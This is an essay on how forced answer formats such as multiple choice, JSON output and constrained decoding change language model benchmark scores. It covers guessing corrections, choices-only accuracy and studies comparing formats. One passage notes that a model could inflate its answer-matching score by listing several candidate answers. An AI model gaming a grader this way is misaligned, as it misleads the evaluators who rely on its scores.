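# How forced output formats change the measured abilities of language models

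## What a forced output format is and when it distorts a score

A forced output format is a rule about the form a language model's answer must take. A test may require the letter of a listed option or a small data record that another program can read, or it may let the model answer in its own words. The score is usually named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, and seldom after the format. Yet the same model can score differently on the same questions in different formats, and then it is not obvious which score to believe.

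Forced output formats are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models. Of these, 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items, and 21.1% used a structured response such as JSON.

A format can affect a model's answer because of how the model writes. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Developers train the model on this prediction task, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against assuming from the outset that its behaviour matches human intuitions about people. Because each token becomes input for the next,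 it can help for the model to write out its reasoning before its final answer, which is called chain of thought. For example, the model can multiply two numbers in one line and use the result in the next. Some models write this reasoning in a hidden scratchpad and show only what follows it.

A multiple-choice test lists the correct answer among several wrong ones, called distractors. With k options, random guessing scores 1/k on average, so the chance level is 25% with four options. JSON is a plain-text notation for data that puts named fields inside braces, as in `{"answer": 54}`. A schema specifies which fields are required and their types, for instance that `answer` must hold a number. Answers in JSON or a similar notation such as XML are called structured output. Software developers want them because a program can extract a named field far more reliably than it can find an answer in a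 paragraph.

The natural point of comparison is free generation, where the model sees only the question and answers in its own words, with no options and no required structure. The format effect is then a subtraction, in percentage points:

format effect = score in the forced format − score in free generation

A model that scores 70% in free generation and 64% in JSON has a format effect of −6 points. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) subtracts the JSON score from the free-generation score, so a format effect of −6 is a tax of 6 in that paper.

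Subtracting one score from the other does not settle which is more valid. Validity is how well a score supports the claim about ability that someone draws from it. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The same JSON score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

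### Four points at which a format acts

Suppose a test contains this question: "A baker fills 7 boxes with 12 rolls each, then sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain?" In free generation, a model might write that 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 30 = 54, then stop.

A format can change what the model sees. In a multiple-choice version, four options follow the question: A) 84, B) 54, C) 114, D) 44. The model no longer needs the exact product, because a rough estimate (something over 80, minus 30) rules out everything except B. Even a blind guess has a one in four chance of being right. The format also adds a small step, since the model has to convert 54 into the letter beside it.

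A format request adds a sentence to the prompt about how to structure the reply and leaves the question unchanged, without answer options. The simplest such prompt in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) is a request for a JSON object with two fields, `reasoning` and `answer`. A compliant reply to the baker question is `{"reasoning": "7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 30 = 54", "answer": 54}`. Nothing forces the model to comply, but to do so it must get the quotation marks, braces and field names right while it does the sum. The order of the fields also matters, because if `answer` comes first, a model without a scratchpad must give a number before it has written any working.

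In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the required structure, and the next token is chosen from the rest. Lee and colleagues point out that this check covers only the next token and does not look ahead to where the permitted tokens lead. Suppose the schema allows a single numeric field and the model was about to start its working with "7 × 12". The decoder allows the 7, because a number can start with 7, and then blocks the multiplication sign. The model can then only add another digit or close the record, so the reply may be `{"answer": 7}`, which is valid JSON even though the 7 was meant as the start of the working. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a schema fixes the shape of the output but not its intent.

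Finally, a format can affect how a grader reads the finished output, so the same output can get different scores. Answer extraction is the rule or program that finds the final answer in the text. If the reply is "54 rolls remain of the 84 he baked" and the rule takes the last number, it extracts 84 instead of 54. If the reply is the correct JSON object inside a Markdown code fence (the marker lines that tell a chat window to display something as code), a strict parser rejects all of it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead use a second model, which sees the reference answer and judges whether the reply means the same. With this method, which they call answer matching, "fifty-four" can pass.

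Real set-ups usually combine several ways of forcing a format. For example, a developer who wants data records from a commercial model may put the schema in the prompt, turn on constrained decoding and parse the output strictly. A single score then reflects the combined effects of all three.

### When the format distorts and when it does not

We can know where a format acted without knowing how it affected what the test measures. If a score changes with the format, the format may have changed the task, added a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, or been part of that ability from the start.

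Multiple choice is the usual example of a format that changes the task. Chandak and colleagues formalise this by giving each question Q a set of correct answers, which for the baker question includes "54", "54 rolls" and "fifty-four". In free generation, the model must produce a response in that set. In multiple choice, the model receives Q with one correct answer and several distractors, and must pick out the correct one. On their account these are different problems, and a model may recognise the correct answer without being able to produce it unaided.

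Hu and Frank (2024) argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that a model's ability to solve a problem lies in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, and that these are the same whether a researcher lets the model write an answer or compares the probabilities of a few fixed ones. Having the model write can even hide the ability, for instance when the correct answer is more probable than the tempting wrong one but still too improbable for the model to write. Free writing and forced choice could therefore test the same ability while making different incidental demands.

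The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In Hu and Frank's reflective-reasoning problems, the probabilities depend only on the problem statement, because the model never reads a list of options. Chandak and colleagues object to tests that print the options in the prompt, which changes the input and therefore the probabilities. For example, researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "54" and "84" after the bare question about the baker without changing the problem, but printing both numbers under the question changes it.

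In other tests the format leaves the task intact but adds a burden unrelated to the ability. Developmental psychologists know this from children, who may understand something and still fail a test because it also requires them to remember several things or hold back a response. Hu and Frank use the psychologists' term for these burdens, "task demands", and illustrate the distinction with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same numbers in a word problem or a set of pictures changes the task demands. By that standard, the story about the baker already adds a demand to 7 × 12 − 30. Braces and field names are also task demands. They are easy to overlook because, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out, things that people find trivial may not be trivial for a model.

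Messick calls this problem construct-irrelevant difficulty. He also describes construct-irrelevant easiness, where clues in an item's format let someone answer correctly in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. A format effect that raises scores therefore deserves as much suspicion as one that lowers them.

In some tests, the format is part of the ability being measured. In a function call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments in a fixed notation, and software executes it. If the baker's stock system expects `set_stock(item="rolls", count=54)`, an ordinary sentence about 54 rolls won't update the stock. Bean and colleagues give structured output as an example of a sub-ability within "agentic capabilities", meaning the capacity to act through software. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to function calling, because there the format constraints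 can be part of what makes an answer correct, not just how it is presented. A grader who excused format errors in such a test would inflate the score. Correct syntax is still only part of the skill, since a well-formed call can go to the wrong function.

Whether a format requirement is a burden or part of the ability depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. He concedes that the line between the two is "tricky and contentious".

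The reply `{"reasoning": "7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 30 = 54", "answer": 84}` is harder to score. It is valid JSON with correct working, but the value in the answer field is wrong. Galeone and colleagues, company researchers testing their own prompt-writing tool, document failures of this sort. A score of zero is too low if the claim is that the model can do two-step arithmetic, but it is right, however good the working, if the claim is that the model can feed a stock system.

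The format may not have caused the slip, since a model can also reason its way to 54 in ordinary prose and then conclude "so the answer is 84". The mismatch contributes to a format effect only if it occurs more often under JSON than in prose. Otherwise it is an ordinary error that two labelled fields made easy to spot. A grader can't give these replies credit just by searching the working for the right number, because that number may appear there only as an intermediate result. Galeone and colleagues ran into this problem with a simple text search and used a second model to judge what the reasoning concluded.

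### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To show that a format lowered a score, an experimenter has to change the format and as little else as possible. In practice, changing the format also tends to change the question, the information in the prompt, how much the model can reason, and the grader.

Both versions need the same questions, because two samples of questions can differ in difficulty. But some multiple-choice questions cannot be answered without their options ("which of these numbers is even?"), and Chandak and colleagues use answer matching only for questions that are specific enough, after rewriting if necessary, to have one inferable answer. Removing the options also removes the chance level, so raw scores need to be corrected for guessing before they are compared.

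The prompt is a subtler problem, since a prompt that asks for JSON rarely asks for JSON alone. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, uses a schema with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, steps with verification and a final answer. That prompt runs to 1,774 characters, against 82 for a plain instruction to think step by step. A gap between the two could come from the braces or from the extra homework. Fan therefore adds a third prompt, of 1,280 characters, which requests the same content in ordinary prose. The total difference then splits in two:

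JSON − plain = (prose − plain) + (JSON − prose)

If a model scored 80% with the plain prompt, 75% with the detailed prose prompt and 68% with the JSON prompt, the total drop would be 12 points, with 5 due to the longer instructions and 7 due to the structure. The prose prompt closely but not perfectly matches the JSON prompt, as it is still about 500 characters shorter.

Room for reasoning means the tokens a model can generate before it must commit to an answer. A model reaches a cap on output length sooner when field names and required sections use up part of it, and a reply cut off before the answer field will usually score zero, however good the working was. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traces one impossible-looking early score to truncated thinking, which could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the format. Some formats remove the room by design. Fan notes that when a developer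 forces a function call, models in practice write only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. A multiple-choice prompt that accepts only a single letter has much the same effect.

If a format always leaves a model less room to reason in real use, users experience the combined loss from the format and the reduced reasoning. That combined loss is the right measure for someone choosing a format for a product. Explaining the loss requires separating the two effects, because the same schema with a `reasoning` field might lower the score much less.

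The grader has to be equally accurate in both formats, and running the same code on both doesn't guarantee this. For example, a rule that takes the last number may work well on short prose but badly on a record whose final field holds a confidence rating. When Lee and colleagues tested competition mathematics, fixed rules missed correct answers inside some kinds of markup, which exaggerated how much the formats lowered scores, so they used one model to grade all formats. Bean and colleagues recommend validating any automated parser, testing formatting skill separately, and allowing retries, so that a syntax error isn't counted as a failure to solve the problem. But a model that retries the JSON also gets another chance to solve the problem, so free-form answers need the same number of retries.

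## Choosing an option versus producing an answer

Frederick Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays. As Chandak and colleagues recount, he later warned that tests built on them reduced learning to finding shortcuts. A similar complaint about testing language models this way is that a model that picks the right option might fail to produce the answer without seeing the options, so its score overstates what it can do.

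People mostly use language models to produce answers, not to choose among options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple choice. Yet multiple choice made up 66% of the tasks in Meta's 2024 announcement of its Llama 3.1 models.

The options must also contain information that the question lacks, and they often do. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with up to ten options. The question is about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. Nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin and the correct one is 0 with no unit, so someone who knows nothing about entropy could spot it as the odd one out.

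Finally, models must use this information, and they may not. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 for the entropy question, found no such option and chose the nearest, 3.2. Without the options it gave 2.89, so it was wrong both times and the missing unit didn't help. Only an experiment can show how often the options help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong.

Someone could accept the claims about answer options but still disagree that producing an answer is closer to how models are used. If a hospital wants a model to choose from a fixed list of billing codes, multiple choice may be the fairer test.

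The distinction that Chandak and colleagues draw between the two tasks can be put in symbols. Write M for the model, Q for the question, A for its set of correct answers, a for the correct option and w₁ to wₙ for the distractors. The model passes in free generation if

M(Q) ∈ A

and in multiple choice if

M(Q, {a, w₁, …, wₙ}) = a

They then argue that choosing is easier than checking, by imagining a perfect solver for each task. A perfect checker, which can tell whether any single answer is right, could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. A perfect chooser could not judge a single answer, because it relies on one of the options being correct.

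Whether producing an answer is harder than checking one depends on the question. If there is only one correct answer, anyone who can always produce it can check any other answer by comparing the two. Producing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows; almost anyone can name an odd number. Checking can then be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but hard to tell whether two large, tangled networks have the same structure. The formal argument therefore supports the complaint mainly for questions with one or very few correct answers, the kind exams tend to contain.

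Real models are not perfect solvers, so Chandak and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen models of several sizes on all three tasks. The models scored far higher on multiple choice than on the other two tasks, where their scores were similar. On MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters appeared close to the ceiling in multiple choice, but even the 32-billion-parameter models were right only about 60% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves.

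### What guessing alone predicts

Part of any gap is luck, and simple arithmetic can remove it. Let F be the share of questions that a model answers correctly in free generation. Suppose it also gets these right when it sees the options, and picks at random among the k options on the rest. The rest is a share of 1 − F, and a random pick succeeds in 1/k of those cases, so

predicted multiple-choice score = F + (1 − F)/k

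If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options (F = 60%), guessing on the rest with four options would raise its expected score to 60 + 40/4 = 70%. If it scores 80%, the format effect is +20 points, of which 10 come from guessing and 10 from seeing the options.

Raman and colleagues call that remainder "exploitation" and write it as

E = (multiple-choice score − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

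which is the same correction rearranged. For the example it gives (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.10.

Guessing helps weak models more than strong ones, so the correction matters when comparing them. With four options, guessing adds 20 points to the score of a model that gets 20% in free generation, but only 2.5 points to one that gets 90%. If a weak model loses more than a strong one when the options are removed, the reason may just be that it gained more from guessing. Guessing also shrinks the gap between any two models to (k − 1)/k of its size in free generation, so a 40-point lead becomes a 30-point lead with four options. Both effects are weaker with more options. With ten options, the model at 60% would be expected to score 64%.

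Some researchers run the correction backwards and estimate the free-response score from the multiple-choice score, as (score − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options. With four options, an observed 80% becomes 73.3%, which is 13.3 points above the measured free-response score of 60%. On the multiple-choice scale, the same excess is 10 points, because a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 70%. The two figures are easy to confuse.

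Neither version is exact. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. The formula attributes the success above chance to the options, although it came from partial knowledge. A model may also answer a question correctly without the options but incorrectly with them. If the options add 15 correct answers in a hundred beyond luck and cause 5 errors, the formula gives only the net gain of 10.

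### Reasoning before or after the options

The experiment by Raman and colleagues is the broadest test of whether models use the answer options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), its successor MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and several sets of mathematics problems. Eleven of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to write a chain of thought before every answer. Each benchmark had a version with options and a version without, with the same questions and correct answers. They made the free version of multiple-choice benchmarks by removing the options. For benchmarks that came without options, they used a version with options added, and for most of these sets the wrong options were incorrect answers that 60 open models had given.

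The conditions differed in whether and when the model saw the options. In one, it never saw them. In another, the options came with the question, so the model could reason about them. In a third, it reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to reply with a single letter.

The baker question from the previous section, with its options 84, 54, 114 and 44, shows why it could matter when a model sees the options. Suppose the model miscalculates and gets 64. If it can see the options while it works, the absence of 64 gives it a reason to try again. If it sees them only afterwards and must reply at once, it can do little more than pick the nearest number, 54, which happens to be correct.

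Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning than when they were given no options. The difference was even larger for reasoning models. Nearly every model still scored higher with options after the scores were corrected for guessing.

Picking the number nearest to their own answer explains only a minority of the gain that reasoning models get from seeing answer options. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them, and checked whether the correct option was the closest to the model's wrong free answer. It was in about 23% of cases for reasoning models. The share was much higher for some small models without reasoning training, including Gemma 3 12B at 86%.

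When models reasoned before the options appeared and then replied with only a letter, multiple choice remained a good proxy for their performance without options. This suggests that the problem comes from reasoning over the options rather than from answering with a letter. Most reasoning models can't be tested this way because they start reasoning again once the options appear. The Qwen3 models were an exception because their reasoning can be switched off, which Raman and colleagues did for the second step.

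They then made the comparison stricter by subtracting what each model could score from the options alone, without the question (the subject of the next section), and by counting a reason-first answer as correct if the model was right either before or after seeing the options. Even then, all but one of the models they could test this way did better when they saw the options from the start. The Qwen3 models gained more than any non-reasoning model.

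The claim about reasoning models in the paper's title needs qualifying. Reasoning models generally had higher exploitation scores, but the three highest-scoring among them all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Raman and colleagues partly attribute this to a ceiling, since nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. A model that does well without options can't get a high exploitation score, however it uses them. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 77.34% in free generation. Guessing among four options on the questions it missed would raise that to 83%, so even a perfect multiple-choice score would give it only 17 points of exploitation.

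#### Taking the correct answer away

In another set of conditions, Raman and colleagues replaced one option with "No other option is correct", a version of "none of the above". It replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions and a distractor in the rest. A model that looks for the most plausible option will therefore sometimes find only wrong answers among the remaining options.

Reasoning models that first worked on the question alone and then saw these altered options mostly scored 2 to 15 points below their ordinary multiple-choice score. The new option's appeal was a small factor for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which chose it in only 6% of the questions where a correct answer was available. When the correct answer was missing, the model chose the new option 58% of the time and a listed wrong answer the other 42%. Most of the reasoning models behaved similarly,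 although Microsoft's Phi-4 models and Qwen's QwQ did not.

The alteration introduces some bias of its own, however. When reasoning models saw the options without the question, they chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, though it was correct in 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question. Models may therefore have lost some points by treating an unusual option as suspect, rather than by depending on the correct one.

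*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance on questions changed so that no answer was correct. The one exception was Med-Phi, which improved on the Polish exams but not on the English ones. According to the paper, Med-Phi's mainly English training may have interfered with the Polish test, which would make the improvement an accident.

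### Comparing graders with the truth

Free answers are only useful for testing if someone can grade them cheaply and well. Chandak and colleagues therefore compared several ways of scoring a model with a ground truth for its free answers, question by question. They measured agreement with a statistic called Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

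Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement can be high even for a grader that doesn't tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth on 70% of answers, but its π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

For mathematics, they took the hardest level of MATH and the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal supplied the truth. The results differed enormously:

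| Way of scoring | Agreement with the truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, 1.7B grader | 0.97 |
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 as grader | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option shown separately, true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, model sees only the question | 0.07 |

A tiny model can grade well by comparing answers with a reference answer, even if it could never solve the problem. When the far larger DeepSeek V3 grades without the reference, it has to judge the mathematics itself, and its agreement falls from 0.98 to 0.72.

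Of the disagreements between multiple choice and the ground truth, 85% were false positives, where the model chose the correct option but had failed to produce the answer. The true-or-false test put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% or so from answer matching, but it often credited the wrong questions, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

The contrast between 0.26 and 0.97 is still somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher grades the same free answer that the ground truth describes, while the multiple-choice score comes from a separate attempt at the question. A second free answer would presumably also differ from the first in correctness on some questions, so the highest agreement we could reasonably expect from any second attempt is below 1. I would read the 0.26 as evidence that a model's choice on a question is a poor predictor of whether its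 free answer to that question is correct, not as an error rate for a grader.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond have answers in ordinary language, which no program can check reliably. Two members of the team therefore graded about 800 free answers for each benchmark by hand, using web searches and calculators when needed. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The graders also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

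On both sets, the best answer-matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, mostly by accepting wrong answers, and multiple choice did worse still. But the humans and the matching models used the same reference answers, so if a reference is wrong, they will agree on the wrong grade.

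#### Changed scores and changed rankings

Chandak and colleagues then compared 17 models with and without options on the questions that had survived the human screening. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points across models, and the best model reached 60%. That 2025 figure is a poor estimate of what the much stronger models of 2026 would score, but the results show that a benchmark can look nearly solved in multiple choice and still leave much room for improvement in free generation.

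The models' ranking also changed, which matters more to someone choosing between them than a uniform drop would. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to produce answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. No ranking changed significantly when Chandak and colleagues used a different matching model. They suggest that companies tune their commercial models for chat, while developers of open models pay more attention to multiple-choice benchmarks. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

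They also found that models wrote more when they had options. A model would typically solve the problem first, then look for its result in the list. If the result wasn't there, it would try again or assess each option in turn. This fits the account by Raman and colleagues, since the model can tell from the list that something went wrong. The extra text also made multiple choice cost more than answer matching with a cheap grader, even with the grader's fee included.

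### Chatbots reading the news

Testing commercial chatbots with web search is different because much of the difficulty lies in finding the right source. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about same-day BBC reports in six languages. Each question in the main study had five options. To make the wrong options hard to eliminate, the researchers used near-miss numbers and facts attributed to the wrong person.

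To test the effect of the options, the chatbots were given one day's questions both with and without them, which produced 850 pairs of answers. They scored 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three models did the grading. The options therefore raised the score by about 16 points. With five options per question, guessing on the questions they missed would raise the score without options to 76–77%, which leaves about 10 points that guessing doesn't explain.

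The gap was widest for the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, at 22 points. It was 13 points for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The guessing bonus explains part of this pattern, since a chatbot that would otherwise get more questions wrong has more chances to guess correctly.

Unlike in the study by Chandak and colleagues, the chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader the researchers used. The two results are compatible, because with only six systems, one of them far weaker than the rest, a format can change every score without changing the order. A table of 17 models has many more with similar scores that could swap places. Neither study is enough to establish a general rule about whether rankings stay the same across formats.

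### Medical exams without the options

The largest gaps have appeared in medicine. *It is Too Many Options* (2025) introduced FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions in matched multiple-choice and free-response versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39.43 points lower on the free-response version than on the multiple-choice one. *Scientific Reports* published the work later that year as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*, by Singh, Alyakin, Alber and colleagues.

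Newer models show the same pattern. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, 2,576 four-option questions from three sets of medical exam questions. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, and every model lost between about 24 and 40 points. Guessing at random on the questions missed without options would raise the 50.9% to 63.2%, so guessing leaves about 19 points of the average gap unexplained.

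The study paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies. The larger models led by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without, and Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. Multiple choice does narrow the gap, but guessing alone can explain this. A model that guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer will get about a quarter of those questions right, which would shrink a 13.4-point lead by a quarter, to 10.05. On these averages, the options helped the small models no more than the large ones, apart from lucky guesses.

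The evidence on specialised medical models is less consistent. Google's two MedGemma models had the largest losses in the study, 40.0 and 37.6 points, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training increases reliance on options. On the newest of their three question sets, however, the smaller MedGemma lost only 28.4 points, close to the average. In contrast, *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) found that the medically tuned Aloe-Beta models lost relatively little on its free-response version of a medical exam, as did the general model DeepSeek-R1.

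The answer formats a model practised in training may matter more than the subject being tested. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that two models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, performed worse in free response, and considered this expected because developers had trained both specifically on multiple choice. Moving from multiple choice to a ranked list of answers, an even less familiar format, had a stronger effect. Such models have rarely practised free response, so it isn't a neutral baseline for them, and part of the loss may come from that lack of practice.

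The conditions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study also differed in more than the options. Their cost records imply that Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with options and about 530 without, counting both prompt and reply. Across all twelve models, the ratio was roughly three to one. Some of the difference could come from longer prompts, and some from the extra checking that models tend to do when given options. But if a model reasoned much less without options, for whatever reason, the 31-point gap includes the effect of less reasoning.

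### Questions that need their options

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that many questions make no sense without their options. Failing such a question in free generation is not evidence about a model's ability, but it still adds to the measured gap between the two formats.

The screening in these studies shows that many benchmark questions depend on their answer options. Raman and colleagues removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or broke off mid-sentence, which left 62.81% of one large collection and 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues used a stricter screen. They first had a model rate how well each MMLU-Pro question would work without options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. Human graders then checked a sample of 800 of those and accepted only 493.

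Some medical exam questions also don't work as open questions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes converting exam questions into open ones to train a medical language model. The developers dropped questions that depended on a missing image or heart tracing, asked for an exception or the least likely option, or had a reference answer that couldn't be determined from the text alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 of their questions, so some of their 19 unexplained points must come from questions that can't be answered in free form, although their figures don't show how many.

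A sensible question can still leave unclear what kind of answer is expected. Asked what caused a patient's symptoms, a model might name a disease when the reference answer is the bacterium that causes it. Answer options show which kind the examiner wants. Raman and colleagues' formula would count the resulting benefit as exploitation, but providing the options is closer to asking a clear question. Their measure combines three things that we would want to judge differently: spotting the odd one out, testing each option against the question, and learning what the question meant.

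Screening removes the worst cases but also changes the mix of subjects. In MMLU-Pro, questions from law, psychology and history became much rarer, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering, where answers are more often unique. Raman and colleagues narrowed their main comparison further, to questions whose correct answers a program could grade, which favours numbers and formulas. On such questions, a model can use the options by substituting each number into an equation to see which one works. A gap of 30 to 40 points on these questions may be smaller or larger in history or law, and nobody can measure it well there until someone writes history questions with a single short answer.

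Still, unanswerable questions can't explain the whole gap. On the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that two people had judged specific and unambiguous, models lost more than 20 points when the options were removed. For a model that scores 60% in free generation, guessing among four options on the remaining questions would account for 10 points.

### Whether grading errors could produce the gap

A grader that rejects correct free answers could also create a gap. In the medical study, a model that could answer 76.4% of the questions freely and guessed on the rest would get the measured multiple-choice score of 82.3%. The measured free-answer score was 50.9%, so the grader (Claude Sonnet 5) would have had to reject a third of all correct answers to explain the difference. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of the grader's verdicts, in a sample that mixed free answers with another task. Fifty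 verdicts are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they make a rate of one in three very unlikely.

By the same calculation, graders in the news study would have to reject about 15% of correct answers. The three graders, each from a different company, all agreed on 805 of 850 items, so random mistakes are an unlikely explanation, though graders can make the same mistake. News sources often differ on facts, so an answer that a reader would accept could not match the BBC's figure.

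The grading program Raman and colleagues used is harder to assess. It gave no credit for a number with extra decimal places if those digits were wrong, and any correct answer it failed to recognise would have made the options look more helpful than they were. Their study has the largest gaps outside medicine and the most rigid grading, so its exact figures deserve less weight than its comparison of conditions.

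Errors in the other direction are also possible, because the matching prompt used by Chandak and colleagues accepts a reply with additional possible answers as long as it covers everything in the reference. A model could therefore score higher by listing several candidates. Chandak and colleagues did not test for such gaming, and they recommend also reporting multiple-choice scores so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under answer matching. The method is also unsuitable for translation, summaries, proofs and code, where good answers vary too much to be matched against a single reference.

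### When options lower the score

Multiple choice can also hide an ability. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and focus on inflated scores, but their appendix contains examples. They counted how often a model answered a question correctly without options but replied with the wrong letter when shown them. The rate was 0.78% for Llama 3 8B and above 60% for two of the Qwen2.5 models. A capable model would probably not fail this often to find its own answer in a short list. Trouble producing or parsing the single-letter reply seems a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge. Later sections discuss both problems.

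These losses mean that the average gap understates how many individual results the options change. They also limit what the guessing correction can show for a single model. An exploitation score near zero might mean that the model ignored the options, but it might equally mean that the model gained as many correct answers from the options as it lost. In that case, the multiple-choice score would be about right on average but wrong on many individual questions.

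## What the answer options reveal without the question

Answer options can give away the answer, as the missing unit did in the nitrogen question. To find out how often this happens, researchers delete the question and have the model pick from the lettered options alone. The share it gets right is its choices-only accuracy. If the options gave nothing away, this would be near chance, which is 25% with four options.

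In some tests the correct answer appears more often under one letter than the others, so a model that always replies "A" can beat the chance score of 25% without reading anything. Many researchers therefore compare results with a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common correct letter. A score clearly above that baseline shows that correct options differ from wrong ones in a way the model can detect. It doesn't show what the difference is, or whether the model relies on it when the question is included.

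### Surface cues and hidden questions

A model that sees only the answer options can pick the right one for good or bad reasons. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, a surface cue that takes no knowledge of the subject to use. Or it might reason that the other three don't degrade, guess that the hidden question is about recycling, and answer that question, which takes much of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

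Length is another surface cue. Chandak and colleagues reproduce an MMLU-Pro question about what bacterial cells lack, in which the correct option lists six cell parts and each of the nine wrong ones lists three. Wording can also give an answer away. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, asks which ending best continues a short description. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

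The wrong options can hint at the question. The baker question had the options 84, 54, 114 and 44. Someone who saw only these options might notice that 54 and 114 are each 30 away from 84, suspect that the task was to subtract 30 from 84, and take 44 for a mistake in that subtraction. Such inferences are possible because question writers often base wrong options on likely mistakes.

When the options are complete statements, a model may be able to choose the correct one without seeing the question. For example, if one option says that the heart pumps blood and another says that it digests food, the model only needs to know which statement is true.

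### The first tests on language models

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options without the questions. The models were Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral and the much smaller Phi-2. The options came from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 points above the baseline.

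To check whether the models had memorised the tests, Balepur and colleagues restored the questions but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer under all four letters. Only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The scores beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This makes memory of the letters an unlikely explanation, although a model could still remember a correct answer's text without its letter.

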